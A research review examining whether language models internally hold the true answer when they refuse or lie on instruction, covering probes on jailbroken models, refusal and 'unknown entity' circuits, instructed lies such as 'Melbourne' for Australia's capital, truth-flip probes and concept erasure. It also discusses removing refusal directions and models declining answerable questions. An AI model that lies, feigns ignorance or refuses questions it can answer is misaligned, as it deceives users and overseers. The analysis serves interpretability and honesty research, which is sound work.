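Suppose a model's jailbroken estimates of average IQ closely follow national wealth. When the model reads a country's name, its activations probably represent the country's wealth along with its other attributes. A linear probe could then use wealth, region and life expectancy to predict the IQ estimate well, even if the model never computed that estimate while reading the neutral sentence. The probe from the base model would transfer just as well, since the base model also represents wealth. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the probe with a prediction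 from wealth alone, or by looking at countries where wealth would give the wrong estimate.

The same problem affects the evidence from comparisons. Shrivastava and Holtzman sampled 15,000 pairs of names for each question and turned the jailbroken model's choices into a score s for each name with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of individual matches. It assumes that

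probability that A ranks above B = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

They then compared these scores with the probe's predictions. For Gemma-2-9B, the two rankings of occupations correlated above 0.7 for both average IQ and percentage of women. They report the best correlation at any layer, which makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. Both rankings might also depend on related factors such as pay or prestige.

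The percentage of women is a poor example of refused knowledge because Gemma-2-9B refused that question for only about 10% of occupations. It refused the IQ question for about 80%, so that question would allow a more direct test of whether refusals use the answer. Researchers could check whether the decoded IQ figures tend to be lower for the occupations the model refused to rate than for those it rated. If they do, the refusal might depend on the figure or on something correlated with it. Changing the decoded value while the model reads the question would help show which.

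The results support the view that the models store the refused numbers, or information for estimating them, and that a name alone brings some of that information into the activations. They don't show that a number is present during a refusal, because the neutral sentence contains no question to refuse.

### Answers that a model composes as it goes

An answer that is a number takes only a few tokens, whereas a set of instructions may take several hundred. Because a model writes one token at a time, the fifth step of a procedure depends on the wording of the first four, and none of that text exists when a model refuses at the outset. The activations are unlikely to contain the full answer at that point, but the model might have formed some kind of plan.

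In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, planned its rhymes when it wrote couplets. They approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features, most of which respond to a recognisable concept. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the probability of the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.

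According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which re-examines the result on open models, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time in a test on 25 other poems. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the plan changed the output. However, the plan covered only a single word at the end of a short line, and the rhyme had already narrowed the choice. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the other poems or their tools had missed the plan.

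Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for plans that cover a whole response. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt and trained small neural networks to predict properties of the response from them. The predictions beat chance for the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution, the animal that would appear in a story, the option the model would choose after reasoning about a multiple-choice question, and whether the model's answer would be correct. When they followed two of these properties through the response, prediction accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

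Dong and colleagues generously count any prediction clearly better than chance as evidence of planning. Complicated mathematics problems usually need more steps, so a probe could predict the number of steps from a problem's complexity without detecting a plan. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, treats a similar probe result as a sign that the model has settled on a length in advance, but the probe may only be detecting the length requested in the prompt. Neither study includes the kind of intervention that Lindsey and colleagues used.

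Even if these results reflect planning, most of the properties describe a response without supplying its content. Someone who knows that a recipe will have nine steps and run to 300 words still can't cook the dish. The choice of animal and the multiple-choice answer are content, but each is a pick from a few short options, so they are more like Shrivastava and Holtzman's numbers than like a procedure. When a model refuses a request for instructions, it may well represent some facts about the subject, but these studies give no reason to think that it has also worked out the steps. Shrivastava and Holtzman note that they did not test such requests.

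These experiments also examined models that went on to answer. If a model that is about to refuse is planning a response, that response is a refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found that activations just before the first word influence how the refusal will read. They asked Gemma-2-9B about itself, for example what its system prompt (the developer's background instructions) was. It usually declined or deflected by describing itself as a language model.

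Khindkar and Povarova then added a direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but its use of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. The test used only ten questions, but its result fits the yoga example, in which the model cited a danger unrelated to the content of the answer.

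### Models that reason before they refuse

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they respond, so they can work on an answer before refusing. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four such models on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five responses for each chain. An automated evaluator scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

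Suppose a model always refuses a prompt after one chain of reasoning and always complies after another. The scores for that prompt then vary a great deal overall but not at all once the chain is fixed, so the outcome depends on the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found many prompts with this pattern, and fixing the chain reduced the average variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the standard deviation fell to 0.003 with the chain fixed. Other prompts led to a refusal every time. In those cases, the refusal may have been settled before the model wrote any reasoning, or different chains may all have led to it.

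Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts for which the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning. To find out when the outcome was settled, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue from there ten times. In a small model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often decided the outcome. Openings with nearly the same meaning could have opposite effects. For one prompt, the average compliance score over 15 responses was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which suggests that both models had learned to associate certain phrases with refusing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

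Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions for these models. Removing the directions reduced refusals less reliably than in models that answer without reasoning first, and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. A single direction seems to explain refusal less completely when a model reasons first.

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning to see whether it contains any of the requested information by the time the refusal is settled, a simpler check than activations allow. If the first sentence settles the refusal, the model has had almost no room to write any. GPT-OSS-20B has more room, although in an example that Yamaguchi and colleagues print, its reasoning begins by classifying the request as disallowed under a policy. Even if the written reasoning contains none of the requested information, the activations could still contain some.

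## Saying "I don't know"

The clearest case of refusing without representing the true answer is a model that declines because it doesn't know the answer. Researchers have traced how one model produces such a refusal, and none of the steps they found requires the model to represent the answer.

### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar to the model. When they asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. But when they gave it only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, outside any conversation, it added "Pickleball". A sentence that begins this way usually ends with a sport, so a program that continues text will supply one. Training the model as an assistant must have added something that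 prevents this.

To find out what, Lindsey and colleagues traced the features that contributed to the first word of the apology:

1. Features that respond to the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. A general feature for first names contributes to this, so the model seems to treat any name as unfamiliar at first.
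3. Features related to sport promote the name of a sport as the answer.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the sport features, and the model begins to apologise.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". The model therefore declines by default and answers only when something in the question is familiar enough.

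Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. The model then named a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. We would expect this if the model had refused without representing an answer. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical", which suggest uncertainty.

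Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

The circuit can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined.

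Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. Once the model was going to answer, a famous paper in Karpathy's field was a plausible guess. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined this question too.

The "known answer" features are somewhat misnamed, since they can be active when the model doesn't have the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess based on how familiar the name is.

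Before this work, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a direction, each a is the weight on that direction, which is zero for most inputs, and b is a constant vector. Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They scored each direction by how much more often it was active for one class than for the other.

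The best directions worked for all four types of entity and appeared in the middle layers. One was active for known entities, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

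Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a fictional player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed, so these experiments may not reflect how the model normally works.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the attention that extracts facts in the upper layers focused less on unknown names than on known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for names the model knew. The signal that a name is unfamiliar therefore seems to hinder retrieval as well as promote refusal. If that signal appears by mistake, a model could decline a question without extracting the answer it stores.

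A model can also recognise a name and still have the wrong fact stored about it. According to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic, and steering with entity features still works in that case.

### Three things a model might represent

When a user asks for the capital of Australia, a model might represent the answer, "Canberra". It might also represent that it has an answer, or that the question has one. A model can represent any of these without the others. Claude's features for the Karpathy question indicated that the model had an answer when it didn't. A model could also recognise, without searching for a winner, that nobody can know who will win the World Cup in 2090.

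The response alone often doesn't show which of these the model represents. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, has an automated judge count both admissions of ignorance and objections to the question as abstaining. This is reasonable for testing whether a model avoids making things up, but it doesn't tell us why the model declined.

A model may also answer a question despite having some information that it doesn't know the answer. Ferrando and colleagues left out the questions that an earlier Gemma chat model refused, then looked for a direction that distinguished the questions it was about to get wrong from those it was about to get right. The best direction ranked a random wrong answer and a random right answer in the expected order about 73% of the time. It was also active on news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation,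 so it seems to respond to missing information in general.

An informal experiment from 2026 found a much larger gap between what a probe could detect in a model's activations and how the model behaved. It used Llama-3.1-8B and SelfAware, a dataset of 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, which include predictions and contradictory questions. A probe trained on the activations at the last token of each prompt could tell the two kinds of question apart by layer 15 of 32, with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each kind, so always choosing the more common kind would score 50%. Yet Llama abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

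Llama also abstained on about 27% of the *answerable* questions. The experimenters called these over-refusals, but Llama may not have known the answers, in which case it was right to abstain. Its abstentions may have depended more on whether it knew the answer than on whether the question had one.

The experimenters also measured how far each question lay along the direction separating answerable from unanswerable questions. On average, the unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end than those it declined. If this direction controlled abstention, we would expect the opposite.

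The experiment covered only one model, and the experimenters didn't steer it to see whether its abstentions would change. They used a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether Llama had abstained, and checked 15 of its judgements by hand. A more serious problem is that the answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while SelfAware's creators assembled the unanswerable ones separately. The probe may have picked up differences in subject or style, which a classifier might also have detected from the text alone.

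### Probes that may detect a coming refusal

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compares probes with text-only classifiers. In one test, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. A classifier that used only features of the question reached 95.2%, because nearly all of the questions about later events mentioned a year. Kazei therefore counts only a probe's margin over the best text-only classifier as evidence about the model.

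Many researchers train probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly. If refusals count as wrong answers, a probe can do well by detecting that the model is about to refuse. This is a concern for Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 62.9% of Kazei's sample from PopQA, a set of factual questions.

To measure this effect, Kazei removed the refusals and trained the probe again. Llama's margin fell from 24.9 to 20.8 percentage points on PopQA, and from 21.3 to 17.7 points on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. So about 17% of the margin came from refusals. The rest suggests that before writing a word, Llama had some information about whether its answer would be right, and that the text-only classifiers couldn't find this information in the question.

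The result doesn't extend to every model. Qwen3-1.7B's margin on PopQA was only 4.4 points, even with refusals included. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may explain the difference, because it included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had confidently got wrong. The two families differ in other ways too, so this explanation is uncertain. Even in Llama, the probe predicts only whether the answer will be right, not what the answer is.

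Kazei also tested whether Qwen3-1.7B's refusals hid correct answers, using a new set of 784 questions. Kazei found a direction that separated refusals from wrong answers, then pushed the activations away from refusal on 30 questions the model had refused. With a strong push, the model answered 23 incorrectly and still refused five, so at most two answers were right. This direction controls "I don't know" responses, and nobody has tested whether it matches the refusal direction for harmful requests.

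In this set, Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data ended, so we would expect it to lack the answers. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, even though it got 102 of them wrong. For example, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, it confidently named the wrong person instead of Rod Steiger. Its refusals seem to depend more on a recent date in the question than on whether it has the answer.

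Kazei found no feature that marked these wrong answers as a group, and concluded that Qwen answers by default and refuses only when something triggers it to. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku works the other way around. Llama 3.2 3B looks more like Claude, since it refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. The default probably depends on how developers train a model to be an assistant, and a circuit found in one model may not exist in another. Kazei's models were all small, with at most 4 billion weights, and nobody had systematically checked the answer key for the 784 questions.

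### How well refusals track ignorance

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell what it doesn't know, because a model that refused at random could also have one. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this ability with the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if there is no relationship.

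A single response doesn't reveal either probability, so Pan and colleagues ran two passes. They first let a model answer or decline each question, then told it to answer the ones it had declined. They counted right and wrong answers separately for the questions it had initially declined and those it had answered.

To estimate the index from these four counts, they assumed that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to get it wrong. They modelled the scores as jointly normal, found the correlation ρ that best fitted the counts, and converted it with

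Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.28. Suppose a model would get 20% of all questions right if it had to answer them, and it refuses half. Under Pan and colleagues' assumptions, an index of 0.12 implies that it would get about 17% of the refused questions right, compared with 23% of those it answers. With an index of 0.52, the figures are about 8% and 32%, so even a model with the best score would refuse some questions it could have answered.

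Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of the SimpleQA questions, which is consistent with declining by default. A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better at choosing which questions to refuse. Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Across prompts, the standard deviation averaged 39% of the mean for the refusal rate but only 9% for the index, so the prompts mostly changed how often the models refused.

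The 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The index needs a fairly large set of questions to give stable results. It applies only to factual questions, and only when the model can follow an instruction to answer.

### Declining when the answer is stored

A model that says "I don't know" may still have the answer. Even when it isn't feigning ignorance, it may decline because the prompt makes declining easy. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. When the researchers removed that option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%.

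The researchers take this to show that the models could answer but were biased towards abstaining. That is true of some questions, but the figure doesn't mean that the models had the answers to two thirds of the questions. If they either had the answer or guessed between two options, they had it for about 32%, because guessing on the other 68% would get another 34% right. Partial information about many questions may also have raised their accuracy without giving them a definite answer to any.

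The researchers then asked the models whether they had abstained because they lacked the ability to answer or because the questions were unanswerable. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models answered that the questions were unanswerable. Since the models had just done better than chance on the same questions, their explanations are poor evidence of whether they had the answers.

Removing the "Unknown" option shows that a model stores some of the answers it declined to give, but not that it represented them when it declined. Ferrando and colleagues' attention results suggest one way that refusing could prevent a model from retrieving an answer. But a model can start to refuse and still produce the answer. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B strongly towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered correctly, every response began with wording typical of its refusals, such as "As of", but 53% went on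 to give the correct answer.

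## Lying on instruction about a simple fact

A model told to lie needs more information about the true answer for some questions than for others. The information bound implies that lying about a capital takes very little, while lying reliably about a true-or-false statement takes as much as answering correctly. Researchers have studied both kinds of lie by looking inside open models, most with 7 to 70 billion weights.

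### A lie about Australia's capital

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in one word and to "tell a lie or deceive the user", then asked for the capital of Australia. The model answered "Melbourne". They used the logit lens at every layer and token to see which words the model came close to outputting.

Fixed chat tokens separate the question from the reply, as in the refusal experiments. In Llama, they are a marker that ends the user's turn, followed by the word "assistant" between markers that open and close a header. Huan and colleagues call these tokens dummy tokens, but attention can bring information from the question into their vectors.

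The logit lens gave different results at three positions:

1. At the question mark, late layers confidently ranked "Canberra" first. The final layer replaced it with the marker that ends the user's turn, which is what the chat format requires next.
2. At the marker that opens the header, "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth" appeared as candidates, with much less confidence. The final layer replaced them with "assistant".
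3. At the last token, the model settled on "Melbourne".

The true answer was present in the run that produced the lie. The model had already processed the instruction to lie when "Canberra" appeared, because the instruction came before the question. Huan and colleagues report similar patterns with other prompts and questions, but don't count how often the true answer appeared. They also found that answers appear early in this way when the model tells the truth.

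*An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* (Dombrowski and Corlouer, 2024) also used the logit lens to compare lies with true answers. It found that when models lie, they settle on their output in later layers and their predictions are more uncertain. A model that reaches the true answer and then moves away from it would show this pattern, but so would a model that never reaches it, because a question usually has many false answers and only one true one.

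### What the lie depends on

Huan and colleagues then disabled parts of Llama to see which ones the lie needed. A second language model scored each response on a ten-point scale, with true answers at the bottom, convincing lies at the top, and gibberish and clumsy lies in between. Averaged over 200 examples, the results suggest that the model builds a lie in four steps:

1. MLPs at the dummy tokens start the process in the early and middle layers, roughly 1 to 15 of 32. When the researchers switched these off, the model often told the truth despite its instructions.
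2. Around layer 10, the dummy tokens attend to the subject of the question, "Australia".
3. Around layers 11 and 12, they attend to words such as "lie" and "deceive".
4. Around layer 13, the last token reads what the dummy tokens have put together.

Blocking any of these steps made the model worse at lying. Disabling the same parts had little effect when the model was asked for the truth, so true answers seem not to depend on computation at the dummy tokens. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

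Each attention layer in Llama has 32 heads that work in parallel, 1,024 in all, but only a few mattered much for lying. Huan and colleagues searched for the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then for the one that reduced it most when removed along with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model normally got wrong less than 10% of the time but answered falsely more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Removing 12 heads brought the rate of false answers down to about the model's ordinary error rate.

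The effect carried over to longer answers. When the researchers asked for an untruthful account of Jeff Bezos, the model described him as a line cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya. When they removed 20 heads, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

Without the 12 heads, the model tells the truth again, but this shows only that it stores the answer, as removing a refusal direction does. The heads may just carry the instruction to lie. If so, the model without them would process the prompt much like an ordinary question.

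Steering has the same limitation. Huan and colleagues computed a direction from 200 pairs of prompts, each with one instruction to lie and one to tell the truth. When the model was told to lie, pushing its activations towards honesty in layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. This, too, may have worked by weakening the instruction's effect.

### Whether the lie uses "Canberra"

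Huan and colleagues did not test whether the lie depends on the trace of "Canberra". None of their experiments, including those in the appendices, removes that trace while leaving the question and the instruction in place. Blocking attention to "Australia" comes closest, but the model needs the country to produce a plausible lie as much as to answer truthfully. A lower score in that experiment is also ambiguous, since both gibberish and clumsy lies score lower than convincing ones.

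"Canberra" appears at an earlier token than "Sydney", but this doesn't show that the model computed it first, because a model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Attention at a given layer can read only what lower layers have written at earlier tokens. The last token picks up the material for the lie around layer 13, while "Canberra" becomes readable at the question mark only in late layers. If those layers come after layer 13, which seems likely, the readable "Canberra" arrived too late to contribute to that step. The dummy tokens might still have read an earlier trace of it that the logit lens can't decode, or later layers might have used "Canberra" to rule it out as a reply.

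Something probably rules out Canberra, because a model choosing among well-known Australian cities by association alone would sometimes choose it. But avoiding one city takes far less information than identifying the capital. The model may also have learned from its training text that "Sydney" is the usual wrong answer, in which case it could retrieve the lie directly.

To test whether the model uses the true answer to avoid saying it, researchers could remove the component that promotes "Canberra", but only at the question mark. If the model relies on that component, it should answer "Canberra" more often when told to lie. Otherwise, its replies should stay much the same.

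The result of such a test can depend on which direction is removed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes an experiment on 25 prompts for which the model Minerva-7B output a falsehood instead of the truth. The prompts contained false premises, so the setting differs from lying on instruction. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy. Removing the direction the probe used restored the truth in none of the 25 cases, while removing the direction for the false word restored it in 11.

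In those 11 cases, the model probably ranked the true answer close behind the false one. The same method would be informative for Llama. If the model output "Canberra" when "Melbourne" was suppressed, the true answer was probably the next candidate. If it output "Sydney", it was selecting among false answers.

### Lying about true-or-false statements

A model that reliably lies about true-or-false statements has information about which ones are true, but the form of that information remains an open question. The best-known early study, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), tested LLaMA-2-70B-chat on easy statements, keeping only those that a smaller model judged correctly and confidently. With some prompts, the 70B model got more than 95% right when told to be honest and less than 5% right when told to lie.

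Without help, the model did not lie this reliably. It tended to answer "False" whatever the statement. When it lied about a false statement, it often began with filler such as "That's simple!" before saying "true", so the first word of its reply was misleading. Campbell and colleagues fixed this by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely".

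They then copied activations from honest runs into lying runs. Patching the attention outputs in layers 19 to 23 of 80 raised accuracy from about 2% to 63%. Most heads in those layers made no difference. Patching only 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, raised accuracy on scientific facts to 83%. Patching the same heads worked less well on some other topics, such as inventions, where accuracy reached only 40%. Copying activations from lying runs into honest runs made the model lie.

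These experiments show where patching in activations from an honest run can undo a lie. Those activations could have supplied the true answer themselves, so the experiments don't show that the lying run already contained it.

Campbell and colleagues argue that a model scoring far below chance must first work out whether a statement is true and then negate the result. Such a score shows that the model had nearly all the information needed to answer correctly, but not that it represented "true" before "false". A proofreader looking for mistakes, for example, can mark a wrong sentence without first judging it as an honest reader would and then reversing that judgment.

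### Two ways to produce the opposite answer

Campbell and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in honest runs, then applied them to lying runs. In the early and middle layers, some probes were about 90% accurate. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10%, consistently labeling true statements false. Between the earlier and later layers, the directions used by probes trained on honest runs and those trained on lying runs changed from nearly parallel to nearly opposite.

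The model may produce this flip by computing the truth and then inverting it. If so, true and false statements should first separate in the same direction in honest and lying runs, and that direction should reverse only in later layers. If researchers erased the truth before the reversal, the model's lies should avoid the true answer no more reliably than guesses would. When the model lies about Australia's capital, "Canberra" should rank first at the token that produces the answer, until "Sydney" overtakes it at a later layer.

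The instruction may instead change what the model computes from the start. If so, the lying run should differ from the honest run before either represents the truth. When the lying run first separates true statements from false ones, it should do so along a different direction from the honest run, or the opposite one. The model should produce "Sydney" without first representing "Canberra", and it should still lie if a trace of the true answer elsewhere in the model is erased.

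Campbell and colleagues' probes favour the first reading, and so does an informal study of 15 chat models. The experimenters showed each model the same scientific statements with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to lie. At each layer, they computed

- the honest vector, from the average activation for true statements to the average for false ones in honest runs
- the lying vector, computed in the same way in lying runs

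They then measured the angle between the two vectors. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the process had three stages. Honest and lying runs separated around layers 8 and 9, whatever the statement. True and false statements separated around layers 13 and 14, in the same direction under both instructions. From about the same depth, the lying vector rotated until it pointed the opposite way, around layer 19.

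Large models in each family tested completed the rotation and lied when told to. Qwen-1.8B reached the first two stages, but its two vectors stayed almost parallel through the last layer, and it never lied. The experiment used only one lying instruction, so a different one might have made Qwen-1.8B lie.

The two vectors are parallel when they first appear, which we wouldn't expect if the instruction changed the computation from the start. However, they stayed parallel for only a layer or two in LLaMA-2-7B. The instruction had also affected the activations several layers before true and false statements separated, early enough that it could have changed how the model judged them.

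The signal shared by honest and lying runs may also reflect wording rather than truth, since both runs contain the same statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, much like the early truth probes that failed on negation. Probes from the middle layers handled negation much better.

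It is also unclear what the probes detect after the flip. Campbell and colleagues suggest that it could be truth, the intention to lie, or the word the model is about to output. If it is the word, the model has combined the truth with the instruction to choose an answer, without inverting its representation of the truth, which might still be present in another direction. The flip comes well before the layers that do most to promote "True" or "False" directly (roughly 45 to 75), but a model can compute its answer in earlier layers.

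### Erasing the truth from a lying run

Campbell and colleagues also came closest to testing whether a model uses the true answer when it lies. They used concept erasure, which changes activations just enough that no linear probe can tell true statements from false ones. They applied it to five layers at a time, at the last 15 tokens, in both honest and lying runs. For most groups of layers, erasure made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Accuracy changed most with erasure at layers 19 to 23, where patching had also worked best, and at layers 25 to 29.

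This suggests that the model relies on what they erased, as the first reading predicts. But when a model lies almost every time, "this statement is true" and "I will answer False" are almost perfectly correlated, so erasing one also erases the other. The lie might therefore have depended on a planned answer instead of a representation of the truth. The erasure in layers 25 to 29 is especially hard to interpret because it came after the flip.

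Removing a single direction would be an even weaker test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the true answer remained fully readable from a model's activations after the researchers removed one direction that carried it. So a model that still lies after such a removal might be using the true answer to do so.

A better experiment would separate the truth of a statement from the answer the model gives. For example, researchers could vary which symbol stands for "true" from question to question, and reveal this code only after the statement. If they could read the correct verdict inside the model before it had the code, and erasing the verdict at that point made the model guess instead of lie, that would be good evidence that the model computes the truth and uses it to lie.

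### What deceptive instructions change

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied the same kind of lie in newer models. They told seven models to assess statements either truthfully or incorrectly, then compared the answers with the facts. Their figures show that the models differed widely in how often they followed the deceptive instruction, although the researchers write that all of them followed it readily. When told to lie, Llama-3.1-8B got only 10% of plain statements right, while Mistral-7B still got 92% right. Llama-3.1-70B got 60% right, possibly because of the bias towards "False" that Campbell and colleagues had found.

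The figures also allow a simple check on inversion. If a model lied by reversing every answer it would give honestly, its accuracy when lying would be 100% minus its honest accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Type of statement | Correct when told to be truthful | Expected if the model reversed every answer | Correct when told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97% | 3% | 10% |
| Negated | 93% | 7% | 32% |
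| Two claims joined by "and" | 95% | 5% | 25% |
| Varied factual claims (CounterFact) | 76% | 24% | 36% |

Suppose the model reverses a share q of its honest answers and leaves the rest unchanged, regardless of whether they were right. If its honest accuracy is a, its accuracy when lying will be

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a

Solving for q gives about 92% for plain statements and 71% for negated ones, so a reversal that often fails on harder statements would explain the results. But the model might also judge harder statements less accurately, or guess more, when told to lie. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to compare its honest and deceptive answers to each statement, not just the totals.

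Long and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the answer each model had been told to give. The probes' accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, whichever instruction the models received. They infer that the factual signal remains when a model is instructed to lie, and that the lie comes from a later change in which word the model selects.

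The probes don't support this inference. Under the deceptive instruction, the target was "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one. A probe could learn to predict this target equally well from a representation of the truth or of the planned lie. Long and colleagues say a single dividing plane predicts the instructed answer under all instructions. If so, the activations along the direction perpendicular to that plane already represent the lie by layer 14, which suggests an early change. They acknowledge running no causal tests.

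Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to measure how the activations changed. In Llama, truthful and deceptive runs diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while truthful and neutral runs stayed close. These layers overlap with those that Huan and colleagues found critical for lying in the same model. But Long and colleagues averaged over all the statements in a dataset. If half the statements are true, swapping the representations of true and false leaves the average unchanged, so the divergence can't measure such a swap. It more likely reflects the instruction itself.

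Some of the features described as flipping have the same problem. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction, and one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive instruction. The autoencoders use a separate dictionary for each layer, so these are different features. Both seem to track which instruction the model received.

### Shared components and failed lies

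If a model computes the truth before inverting it, it should use some of the same components to detect an error and to lie. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads in seven models by how much their output changed when a user stated a wrong belief instead of a correct one. Pandey also ranked them by how much their output changed when the instruction was to lie instead of to be honest. The two rankings correlated between 0.73 and 0.93. In Gemma-2-2B, the connections between heads also had very similar effects in both comparisons.

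Pandey takes this as evidence that models detect that a statement is false and output it anyway. The evidence is indirect for lying on instruction, because the second ranking compares two instructions. A head could rank highly because it responds to being told to lie, without indicating whether a particular statement is true. Pandey also cites an earlier study by Halawi and colleagues that gave models worked examples with false labels. The middle layers reached the correct answer before heads in later layers copied the wrong label. This is a clearer case of a model computing the right answer and then overriding it, but nobody had told the model to lie.

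*Representations in Motion* (2026) traced activations through the layers for honest answers, successful lies and failed lies, in which the model was told to lie but still gave the true answer. Failed lies followed successful ones along the direction that separates honest runs from lying runs. So that direction seems to represent the instruction to lie, whether or not the model carries it out.

Failed lies followed honest answers along the direction that separates successful lies from failed ones. We would expect this if the model had computed the truth without inverting it, but it could also happen because failed lies and honest answers end in the same word. The direction that separates true from false statements should have been more informative, but failed lies followed neither honest answers nor successful lies along that direction.

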